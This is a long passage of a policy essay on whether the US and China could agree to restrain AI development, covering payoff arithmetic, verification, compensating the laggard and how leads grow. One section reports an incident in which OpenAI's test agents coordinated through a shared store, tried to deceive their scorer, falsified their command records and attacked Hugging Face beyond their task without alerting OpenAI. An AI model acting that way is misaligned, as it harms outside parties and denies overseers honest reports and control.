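The threshold also depends on how bad loss of control is. A value of 0 makes it only slightly worse than losing to the other country. If its value is −1, because it could mean human extinction, the leader prefers restraint once q exceeds about 8 percent, and the laggard once q exceeds about 4 percent. Scher and colleagues reason this way when they call even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. War would lower the threshold further, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

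The size of the lead does not affect whether a deal is possible. With the original values, racing is worth 1.2(1 − q) to the two countries together, whoever is more likely to win. If restraint is worth 1 in total, that value can always be divided so that both countries prefer restraint to racing once q is above 17 percent. For example, if the leader's chance of winning rises to 95 percent, giving 0.8 to the leader and 0.2 to the other country produces the same threshold.

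But the laggard's share has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, and other divisions are much harder to agree on. At the original odds, if restraint gave each country 0.5, the laggard would accept at any level of danger, while the leader would refuse until q passed 40 percent. If restraint gave the leader 0.8 and the laggard 0.2, the leader would accept once q reached 5 percent, but the laggard only once it reached 44 percent. So parity may be unnecessary in principle, but only if China accepts terms that reflect its weakness, and it has objected to such terms in both nuclear and AI talks. Payments between the two countries might help.

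The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is closer to an equal division. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 had already used about four times the upper limit. The limits would stop both countries from training towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not exist. By the arithmetic above, an American government would sign only if it were very worried about losing control of AI.

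### Wanting an agreement and wanting to keep it

Katzke and Futerman think the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustrative table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so they think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

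Katzke and Futerman's result depends on the assumption that racing alone is worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint. In the earlier example, a country that raced alone and was sure to win would get 1 − q, because only loss of control could stop it. The leader would then keep the agreement only if q were above 30 percent, and the laggard only if it were above 70 percent. If q were between 17 and 30 percent, both countries would want the agreement but would also want to break it. A good chance of detecting violations would change this, so verification probably matters more than they suggest.

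Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion more cautiously. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They cut mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because even the winner may not come to dominate. Racing is then as good as restraint against a rival that holds back and better against one that races, so these payoffs alone give a government no reason to hold back. They need two further claims, both plausible, to favour restraint: that cooperation has benefits of its own, and that a country which races makes its rival more likely to race. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

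Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a sensible government would build superintelligence. In it, the United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. Stopping would make sense only if an agreement brought the chance of China building it below 10 percent. In this case, how much Americans trust China matters more than how much they worry about AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium.

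### The Hugging Face incident

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store. Some noticed traces of the others there, and one turned the store into a message board.

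*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also read their records to see how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to deceive the program. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

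The agents also developed a way to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, always on a small scale. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack had nothing to do with their task, and most continued. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion several days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

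This is good evidence that a leading developer can fail to contain its own systems, and that outsiders may suffer when it does. It is much weaker evidence that people could permanently lose control of AI. As far as anyone knows, the agents were only trying to get a passing score, and their activity faded once many of their runs had ended. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which made mistakes, to read the enormous records. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important without their noting it.

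### Who believes in the danger

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They saw "a real risk" that AI could advance too fast for people to understand or control it, and said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

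The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count from the first evening, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn: 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's and DeepMind's. These shares are small, but many senior people signed. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

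Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was too soft because it used the phrase "emerging risks" where its signatories might mean human extinction. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth it because it let people with different fears sign. But it also makes the letter hard to use as evidence for this position, since someone could sign out of concern about hacking or misuse without thinking that loss of control would ruin both the United States and China. Nearly all of the signatures in the early count also came from three Western companies, so the letter provides little evidence of opinion in China.

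The best evidence of Chinese concern came on 16 November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay on AI governance. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same post notes that readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

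The essay does not call for slowing AI development. An official could accept all of it and still conclude that China needs more advanced AI to protect itself. But a journal so close to the leadership would be unlikely to print such a warning if the leadership thought the subject absurd or off limits. Its publication probably shows that Chinese officials can now discuss the danger openly, which they would have to do before negotiating about it.

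Other signs from China are mixed. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers describe. A government safety framework warns that AI may begin to speed up its own progress (Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026). But the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post on *Qiushi* suggests that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they may expect AI to be a powerful tool and see little reason to fear it.

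### How the danger differs from nuclear retaliation

American and Soviet planners could both estimate how many people 100 warheads would kill, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for loss of control of AI. Soares describes the experts as divided between those who see a 2 to 20 percent chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who put it above 90 percent. A government that wants to race can defend that choice by citing a respectable scientist with a low estimate.

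Two governments that agree AI is very dangerous may also still race if each trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. In the earlier example, suppose each country puts the chance of loss of control at 5 percent if it wins and 30 percent if the other does. Racing is then worth 0.79 to the leader, well above the 0.7 it would get from restraint. The laggard also does better by racing, but only very slightly. If both countries instead put the chance at 30 percent whoever wins, both prefer restraint by a wide margin.

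The Hugging Face incident should have reduced that confidence, and it partly did. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier work after the breach, but by early September it had released GPT-6 Astra, a major advance. A company can believe the danger is real and still keep developing AI, especially if it thinks it is more careful than its competitors.

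Safety research could also remove the danger of losing control of AI, and with it this reason to agree. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union preserved their mutual vulnerability by limiting missile defences, but no government would agree to limit research on keeping AI under control, and both Washington and Beijing should hope that it succeeds. If American researchers learned to control superintelligence first, Washington would lose its main reason to hold back, while Beijing would still fear American dominance. Sharing the method would make China's AI safer but also make it easier for China to race. An agreement that rested only on fear of losing control might end just as the American lead became most useful.

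### Whose restraint matters

The leader's project is the most likely to reach superintelligence first, so most of the danger to the laggard comes from the leader's AI. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, and the chance of loss of control is 20 percent whichever country wins, the leader's AI accounts for 16 of those 20 percentage points and the laggard's for 4. A laggard that dropped out alone would give up its chance of winning and still face the same danger. It needs the leader to slow down, while its own restraint adds little to anyone's safety at first. Washington's main gain from signing with China would be the freedom to slow its own companies without losing the lead.

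China might prefer to let the United States slow down alone. Suppose American companies held back until the two countries had equal chances, and the extra time cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent. China's position would then be worth 0.54, compared with 0.3 under an agreement. The United States' position would also be worth 0.54, compared with the 0.67 it could expect from continuing to race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that companies and policymakers both fear that slowing alone would let China take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause.

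Washington could make its own slowdown conditional on China's. Katzke and Futerman give a conditional promise as one example of how rivals might build confidence, but they think no realistic promise is strong enough when a state's survival is at stake, and they rely on verification instead. A conditional offer would at least stop Beijing from counting on an American slowdown that it doesn't have to match. But it would also bring back the problem of a speed limit that keeps China in second place, since China would have to give up its chance to catch up to reduce a danger that comes mostly from American laboratories. Chinese negotiators could reasonably object to letting the country that creates most of the risk keep its lead.

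They may also doubt American motives. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) urges people to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to use it as a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

### Whether it would take a crisis

The Cuban missile crisis led to agreements quickly because it made leaders feel a danger they had already known about. An AI disaster might do the same for the danger of losing control of AI, but it would have to frighten both governments in roughly the same way. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev each knew whose missiles were where and what would happen if they were launched. After an AI disaster, the two governments might spend months arguing over whether it was an accident, an attack or bad engineering by one company.

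The Hugging Face breach was a small test of this argument. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI slowed its frontier development. More than 100 companies signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for AI cyberattacks. The effect was much weaker in Washington and Beijing. The breach harmed an outside company but killed no one, and a Chinese official could see it as proof that OpenAI was careless and conclude that it held no lesson for China.

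A larger shock might produce more, but waiting for one is a poor plan. The agreements of 1963 dealt with communication and fallout, and limits on missiles took another nine years. Governments are unlikely to have that much time if AI is improving itself. The next incident may also be harder to learn from, since the agents in July were already trying to falsify their records and more capable ones might succeed. And people might not recover from a disaster bad enough to convince everyone. It would be better to prepare the tools for slowing down before anyone needs them, as the employees who signed the July letter proposed.

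### AI risk as a pathogen

An agreement might also start with warnings instead of limits. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that a hotline between two capitals suits weapons that a few states keep in known places under a chain of command. AI models spread much more widely. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. American companies use them too. Yang wants an early-warning system for AI in place of a symbolic hotline, and complains that the channel Washington has proposed is little more than an open line between two senior officials, with no standing technical body.

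Early warning suits unequal rivals better than a treaty does. A country can benefit from hearing about a disease outbreak even if its laboratories are worse than its neighbour's, and it can report one without having to stop its research. China and the United States could share warnings about uncontrollable AI in the same way, without China accepting second place or the United States giving up its lead.

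The July incident shows how such a system could help. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing would have seen an intrusion from the United States, and OpenAI would not have known for days that its own test was responsible. Technical staff on both sides who already knew each other could have exchanged evidence before either government decided how to respond. Thorbecke similarly proposes direct channels between companies and researchers, though she also wants the two countries to slow the race.

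But governments do not always report outbreaks. The first SARS cases appeared in China in November 2002, and Beijing did not notify the World Health Organization until February 2003. AI companies would also have reasons to stay silent, because a report might reveal what an unreleased model can do or expose a weakness that the other country could use. Public health also has the advantage that hardly anyone wants a disease to become more infectious, whereas companies and governments are competing to make AI more capable.

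An early-warning system could give both governments the same evidence about how often AI escapes control and how hard it is to stop, though it would not make either country hold back. If the incidents became more frequent or more serious, the two governments might come closer to agreeing on how great the danger is, and the case for restraint would depend less on each side's faith in its own engineers.

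## The case for compensating the side that stays behind

Two countries can share warnings without holding back. Holding back is a bigger sacrifice, and for the laggard it means giving up the chance to catch up. Benefit-sharing can compensate for that loss. If the compensation were large enough and China trusted it, China might choose to stay behind because it would be better off than if it kept racing.

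### What the leader could offer

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) separates benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Sharing benefits, such as aid or supervised use of a model, leaves the balance of power between two states roughly unchanged, while sharing power shifts it. Justen's examples of power-sharing are giving the other state offensive weapons, a veto over the leader's AI decisions, or a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough chips run it). The distinction is blurry because a large enough transfer of money also shifts power.

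| Offer | Possible form | Can the leader take it back? | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Supervised use of a model one to three generations old | Yes, at once | Small, unless the laggard trains on the outputs |
| Compute | Cloud time, or the chips themselves | Cloud time yes, delivered chips no | Large if the laggard can train with it |
| Income or equity | Cash, or shares in AI companies | Cash no, shares often yes | Small at first |
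| Defensive technology | Tools for repairing software or detecting pathogens | Partly | Small to moderate |
| Security guarantees | A promise to defend a state, or not to attack it | Yes | None |
| Votes | A seat or a veto in a joint project | Yes, if the leader holds the machines | Large for a veto |

The offers that require the least sacrifice from the leader tend to be the ones it can cancel, so a suspicious rival will value them least. Some offers also have side effects. Justen warns that sharing better missile defences could upset nuclear deterrence.

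Money is the simplest payment to describe. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) discusses two ways to provide it. Under a "Windfall Clause", AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Alternatively, a public fund would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends abroad. Shares would suit a country that is behind and fears missing out, because they would be worth most if American AI succeeded.

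But other people have a claim on the money that would compensate China. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests taxing the relevant companies, or capital gains, to support people who permanently lose their jobs to AI. American voters would probably put that ahead of payments to China. The record on foreign aid is also discouraging. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations' aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

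### Proposals for sharing

Most of these proposals have been aimed at poorer countries. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed a joint project whose treaty would include a way to divide the benefits among members. States that would otherwise be bystanders would get some influence over AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such ideas, likewise treats shared resources as a way to attract states that are not at the frontier.

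In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a fuller bargain, led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and keep advanced chips and cloud computing away from outsiders who could undercut the first two commitments. The benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

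The threat of expulsion would work well on a country that has American chips and depends on them. China is already subject to US export controls, so expulsion would only put it back where it started. O'Keefe left open whether China could join, but expected the scheme to be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside.

Amodei made a harsher version of the offer in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would use AI to secure military superiority and share AI's benefits with every country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become more isolated, until even the worst adversaries would be better off agreeing to "give up competing with democracies" in return for the benefits. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme for sharing civilian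 nuclear technology.

Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomed Amodei's essay and described how the plan might end. Beijing would get AI-enhanced goods and services if it stopped its aggression against its neighbours, and AI would then break Chinese censorship and help citizens build a movement for democracy. The Communist Party could hardly regard this as compensation, since the party might lose power if it accepted.

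Dennis and colleagues identify three kinds of motive for sharing AI's benefits: economic growth in poorer countries, those countries' wish to control their own technology, and the strategic interests of the states leading in AI. They mention sharing with a rival only briefly. If the United States became extremely dominant, it might offer limited benefits to assure competitors that their basic economic and security interests would survive. But competitors would also have the least power to make the United States keep its word in that situation.

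*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which China is compensated while it still has some leverage. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war if American development continues. The two governments agree that the United States will go slowly, and most of the monitoring applies to the American side because China has so little compute. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of American growth. The United States would agree to both slow down and compensate China only if it took the threat of war seriously.

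### The non-proliferation bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is the closest thing to a working example. It divided the world into five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 and everyone else. The others promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear facilities. In return, they got three promises:

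- Access to civilian nuclear technology, with "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.
- The benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for work such as digging canals, at a low price.
- Negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

The first promise was kept fairly well. South Korea, for example, built a large nuclear power industry and now exports reactors, and the IAEA has helped many poorer members use nuclear techniques in medicine and farming. But after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main suppliers agreed among themselves to restrict exports of the most sensitive equipment, and many developing countries felt the suppliers had changed the terms. O'Keefe acknowledges that some of these countries think such programmes have fallen short.

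Peaceful nuclear explosions turned out to be dirty and impractical, so nobody ever received one and this part of the compensation was worth nothing. A laggard in AI would run the same risk if it accepted a specific product, such as access to one generation of models, that might be obsolete by the time it arrived.

The disarmament promise fared worst. The world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until 1986, when they held roughly 70,000 warheads. They have since fallen to about 12,000, mostly because Washington and Moscow made cuts from around the end of the Cold War onward. None of the five has disarmed, and China's arsenal is growing. The treaty set no deadline and no penalty, and by the time the other states could see that the five would not disarm, they had already given up what they had to bargain with.

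The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995, and only North Korea has announced that it was leaving. States without nuclear weapons stayed partly because each gained from its neighbours' restraint. West Germany and Japan, which could certainly have built a bomb, also had American protection. The treaty shows that states will accept a permanent second rank, but help with reactors was probably a small part of why they did. China would get no comparable security from an AI freeze if the country it feared most kept its frontier models.

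### Whether shared technology becomes a weapon

Dodge and Hochberg see Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's December 1953 proposal that countries pool nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use, as a warning. They cite histories of India, Pakistan and Iran to show that some of the technology and trained people from that period later served weapons programmes. They conclude that when a government is determined to build a weapon, an agreement to share dual-use technology only makes the job easier.

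India is the strongest example for those who argue that sharing nuclear technology spreads weapons. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use them peacefully but did not have to accept inspections, and the plutonium for its 1974 test came from that reactor. One can reply that the sharing lacked enforcement, which the NPT's inspections were partly meant to fix. Justen also thinks Atoms for Peace may have spread weapons capability, but takes this as a reason for states to be careful about what they share.

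Refusing to share nuclear technology would not necessarily have stopped it from spreading. According to AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, American and Soviet commercial interests competed to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries even as the two governments signed arms control agreements. A country that the United States refused could often try another seller, as it can with AI today.

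Access to AI is also easier to control than reactor technology was. A company that lets foreigners use a model over the internet can monitor them, limit their use and cut them off, whereas a country that trains foreign physicists cannot take back what they learn. This control addresses much of the objection but not all of it, because Chinese companies that already distil American models could learn more from large-scale, lawful access. An agreement could reduce this risk by offering older or narrower models, though China would value them less.

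O'Keefe's worry is similar to Dodge and Hochberg's. If a state can leave the agreement and keep the compute and model weights it received, those benefits will have helped it race. O'Keefe wants benefits that strengthen the recipient while it complies but are of little use if it defects. Chinese officials might describe this arrangement as dependence.

### What the payment has to cover

A deal is possible if the payment covers what the laggard gives up and costs the leader less than the leader gains. In the earlier race-or-restrain example, suppose the chance of losing control of AI is 25 percent, and the leader again has an 80 percent chance of winning if nobody loses control. Racing is then worth 0.63 to the leader and 0.27 to the laggard. Restraint is worth 0.7 to the leader, a gain of 0.07.

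In the earlier example, restraint was worth 0.3 to the laggard. A freeze that locks in the gap might be worth only 0.22. The laggard would then lose 0.05 by signing instead of racing, so a payment between 0.05 and 0.07 would leave both sides better off than if they raced.

| Chance of loss of control | Most the leader would pay | Least the laggard would accept | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
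| 20% | 0.03 | 0.07 | No |
| 25% | 0.07 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 30% | 0.11 | 0.03 | Yes |

With these values, a deal becomes possible at about 23 percent. Payment therefore helps when two governments already worry about AI but disagree over terms. It does little when governments think the danger is small, because the leader then gains too little from restraint to compensate its rival for staying behind.

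The table assumes that a payment costs the leader as much as it is worth to the laggard. Some benefits cost the leader much less. For example, sharing a medicine that American AI has already designed costs little. If the leader could find benefits worth two and a half times their cost, a deal would just be possible at 20 percent. Dennis and colleagues give a small existing example: the United States shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, because everyone loses when satellites collide.

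Compensating the laggard with compute can instead encourage it to race. Suppose the leader gives the laggard chips worth 0.06, and they raise its chance of winning a race from 20 to 30 percent. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.28 to the laggard, but taking the chips and going back to racing is now worth 0.33, so the compensation gives it a reason to leave the agreement. Dennis and colleagues cite formal models in which sharing technology similarly narrows the gap and draws in a laggard that might have stayed out of the race.

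States that expected Washington to pay them to slow down could also speed up their AI programmes first to gain bargaining power, Justen notes. In the example, a laggard that first raised its own chance of winning to 30 percent could refuse anything below 0.11, more than twice its earlier minimum. The leader would still pay, because a rival's restraint is worth more to it when the rival is stronger. Washington would pay less if it made an offer early, but a public offer would itself encourage China to build up.

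### Getting paid once the leverage is gone

China's bargaining power comes from its ability to keep racing. Several years into a freeze, its best researchers would have moved to other work and its chips would be old, while the United States might have kept more of its advantage. Washington would then have little reason to keep paying. Dennis and colleagues warn that if a provider withdrew such benefits, a recipient that had planned around them could end up more vulnerable than before.

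The Soviet Union once broke a promise to share nuclear weapons technology with China. In October 1957 it agreed to give China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make its own, but in June 1959 it backed out by letter. China went ahead alone and gave its first bomb the code name 596, after the year and month of the letter.

Even moderate doubt about whether the leader will pay can make its offer too small. If the leader promises 0.07, the most it could afford in the example, and the laggard needs 0.05, the laggard must think there is at least a 71 percent chance of being paid. People have suggested several ways to make the promise more credible.

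If the United States paid half at signing, China would need only a 43 percent chance of receiving the rest for the deal to be worthwhile. But the United States would risk China taking the first half and resuming its work. Justen suggests small, reversible steps, in which China would halt its frontier programme but not dismantle it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. China would keep some leverage for as long as the idle programme was worth restarting, which may not be long if American AI keeps improving.

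Justen also mentions escrow, in which a neutral party holds something valuable that a state loses if it breaks the agreement. The deposit has to be worth more than the leader could gain by cheating. In the example, a leader that has paid 0.06 keeps 0.64 under the agreement. If it broke out alone and was sure to win, it could expect 0.75, so the deposit must exceed 0.11. The deposit would have to grow as safety research made AI easier to control. If research cut the chance of losing control to 10 percent, breaking out would be worth 0.90 and the deposit would have to exceed 0.26.

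Finding a custodian would be hard too. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and Switzerland joined the sanctions. Beijing would not leave its compensation anywhere that Washington could get it frozen, and Washington would be just as wary of a bank under Chinese influence.

Data centres could serve as the deposit instead of money. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, contains a proposed agreement called Plan A. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States would build new data centres in Mongolia and China would build in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without killing anyone if the deal broke down. Each side might also control switches that disable the other's new chips. China could then take away what the United States had gained since signing, which would give it leverage that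 a country that agreed to stay behind would otherwise lack.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that valuable and deliberately exposed data centres invite seizure, sabotage or a first strike during a false alarm. Unlike a missile submarine, a data centre in Mongolia cannot hide, so its owner would be tempted to use it before losing it. Friedman also doubts that Canada and Mongolia would agree to host them.

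If China owned part of a common AI programme, it wouldn't have to rely on American generosity. It could hold shares and votes in the programme, or sit with the United States on a governing council like the one Scher and colleagues propose. Washington could overrule a minority vote, so China would probably want a veto. China would also care where the machines were, because the American government could quickly lock it out of a project run in Texas. But if China held its own copy of the weights, it would be at the frontier, which is what the United States would be paying to avoid. The MAGIC proposal faces a milder form of this problem, since it calls for an international staff but accepts that security might restrict who could join.

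Joint owners must also make decisions together. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A only half a deal because the plan details how to make computing visible to governments but contains no decision-making procedures.

**Guarantees built into chips.** *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a secure processor attached to each AI chip that could make verifiable claims about what the chip had done and would do. In principle, such a processor might reserve part of an American data centre for Chinese users and prevent the centre's owner from cutting them off. China would have to trust the processor, a concern Aarne and Petrie take seriously, citing suspicions that the American National Security Agency had planted weaknesses in two encryption standards.

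For rivals who cannot trust each other, they propose that each side design and make its own processor, and that the device shut down unless the two processors agree. The protective enclosure could also have layers from each side, one inside the other. They think the extra cost might be tolerable, at perhaps 10 percent of the price of a chip instead of 5 percent. They also expect the first versions to be improvised and not fully trustworthy between countries. Even a perfect device could protect only promises about computing. It could not make Congress send money or stop an army from taking over the building.

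Justen believes all the usual ways of making promises credible may fail if one state comes close to a decisive strategic advantage, because it could then break any agreement with almost no consequences. China might refuse a deal just because it expected this, even if it never happened. These methods are therefore more useful for an agreement that starts early and keeps the leader from getting that far ahead.

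### Two offers in 2026

The proposal in China Books Review to let Anthropic's Mythos model check the code of selected Chinese firms, in return for Chinese restraint, was a small form of such compensation. This help would be hard to take back, because Washington cannot restore a flaw once a firm has repaired it. According to the essay, the help would be most valuable for China's homegrown software. China benefits for free when American companies repair software used worldwide, but nobody abroad is repairing the software it makes itself, and platforms built to suit state surveillance offer attackers a large target.

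Those are also the systems that Beijing would least like to show to American engineers, who would see flaws that had not yet been fixed. The benefit would also come only once, although the restraint would have to continue. A longer arrangement would depend on continued access, which Washington can stop quickly. Dodge and Hochberg describe how a Commerce Department letter in June led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its sister model Fable from public release. The models were back on 1 July, but a Chinese firm that relied on them would have learned that it might lose access with little notice.

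The other case involved chips, which several proposals treat as the main inducement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers four arrangements and calls access to advanced chips a key incentive for joining each. In January 2026 the Trump administration lifted its outright ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Amodei, in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Four months later China had still not bought any H200s. Phil Kerpen reported in a Washington Times opinion piece that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had testified that no sale was final and that Chinese policy was an impediment.

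This was an ordinary sale, with a 25 percent export tax and no request for restraint, so it doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a real offer of compensation. China may have been holding out for better chips or a lower price. It had also restricted American chips in state-funded data centres, and Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 95 percent in 2022 to zero in 2025. This suggests that Beijing is willing to go without some computing power now so that Huawei and other Chinese firms have customers. Chinese negotiators complain about export controls, but they may want the controls lifted without wanting to depend on American chips.

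### Why a great power costs more to persuade

A smaller state gives up little by forgoing frontier AI, because it was unlikely to get there. It mostly wants useful products, which the leader can supply without risking its own position. CNAS (2025) advised Washington to help partners get valuable AI applications so that they would feel less need for their own frontier computing. The Carnegie Endowment described a deal that would let a Saudi company buy 18,000 advanced chips, enough for a serious commercial business but not enough to threaten the American lead. It judged that the danger would begin if Saudi or Emirati companies got more than about 400,000 chips over two years.

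Smaller states can also join an AI framework without conceding anything to a rival. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar, which are not on friendly terms, entered the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January. Both already relied on the United States for much of their security.

China has no stronger ally to rely on, and the offer to protect its interests would come from the United States, the state it worries about most. China would also be giving up a real chance at reaching the AI frontier, along with whatever military power that brought. The NPT counted China among the five states that could keep their nuclear weapons, so it never attempted such a bargain with China, which joined only in 1992.

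Beijing also sees itself as a provider of benefits. "Shared benefits" is one of three basic principles in China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Dennis and colleagues say includes help with AI infrastructure for poorer countries. O'Keefe expected an American-led scheme to compete with Chinese technological aid that came with fewer conditions. A Chinese leader who agreed to stop AI work in China in exchange for last year's American models would have much less to offer poorer countries.

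China would need less compensation if the United States asked it to give up less. Justen suggests that Washington could share narrow defensive models with a competitor that credibly promised to stop certain high-risk kinds of development and not to steal American weights. China could accept those terms and keep building ordinary AI. It would still have its researchers and chips if the United States stopped compensating it, so it would need to trust American promises much less.

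## Whether AI leads compound or erode

The value of an agreement to China depends on how the American lead in AI would change without one. People who want to wait for parity expect the lead to shrink, while those who want to lock it in expect it to grow. China can expect worse terms the longer it holds out if the lead grows, but the United States has more reason to settle early if it shrinks.

### Months and multiples

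A lead measured in months can grow or stay constant, or it can shrink as the laggard copies the leader. The gap in capability depends on both the length of the lead and how fast AI is improving. If capability keeps doubling every four months, as McGuire estimates, an eight-month lead makes America's best AI four times as capable as China's, and the ratio stays at four as long as both numbers hold.

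Now suppose each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the last, starting at four months, and China follows the same path eight months behind. When China starts, the United States has already completed about 2.3 doublings and is about 5 times ahead. Eight months later the United States has completed about 7.2 doublings and China 2.3, so the United States is about 30 times ahead, though its lead in time is still eight months.

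| Pace of progress | Lead now | Ratio now | Lead in eight months | Ratio in eight months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four months | 8 months | 4 | 8 months | 4 |
| Same, and the leader pulls away | 8 months | 4 | 12 months | 8 |
| Same, and the laggard copies | 8 months | 4 | 4 months | 2 |
| Each doubling 20 percent shorter | 8 months | 5 | 8 months | 30 |
| Same, and the laggard copies | 8 months | 5 | 4 months | 9 |
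| Each doubling 60 percent longer | 8 months | 3 | 8 months | 2 |

In the fifth row, China halves the US lead in months but ends up further behind as measured by the ratio. To keep the ratio at 5 while progress accelerates, China would have to cut the lead to less than three months.

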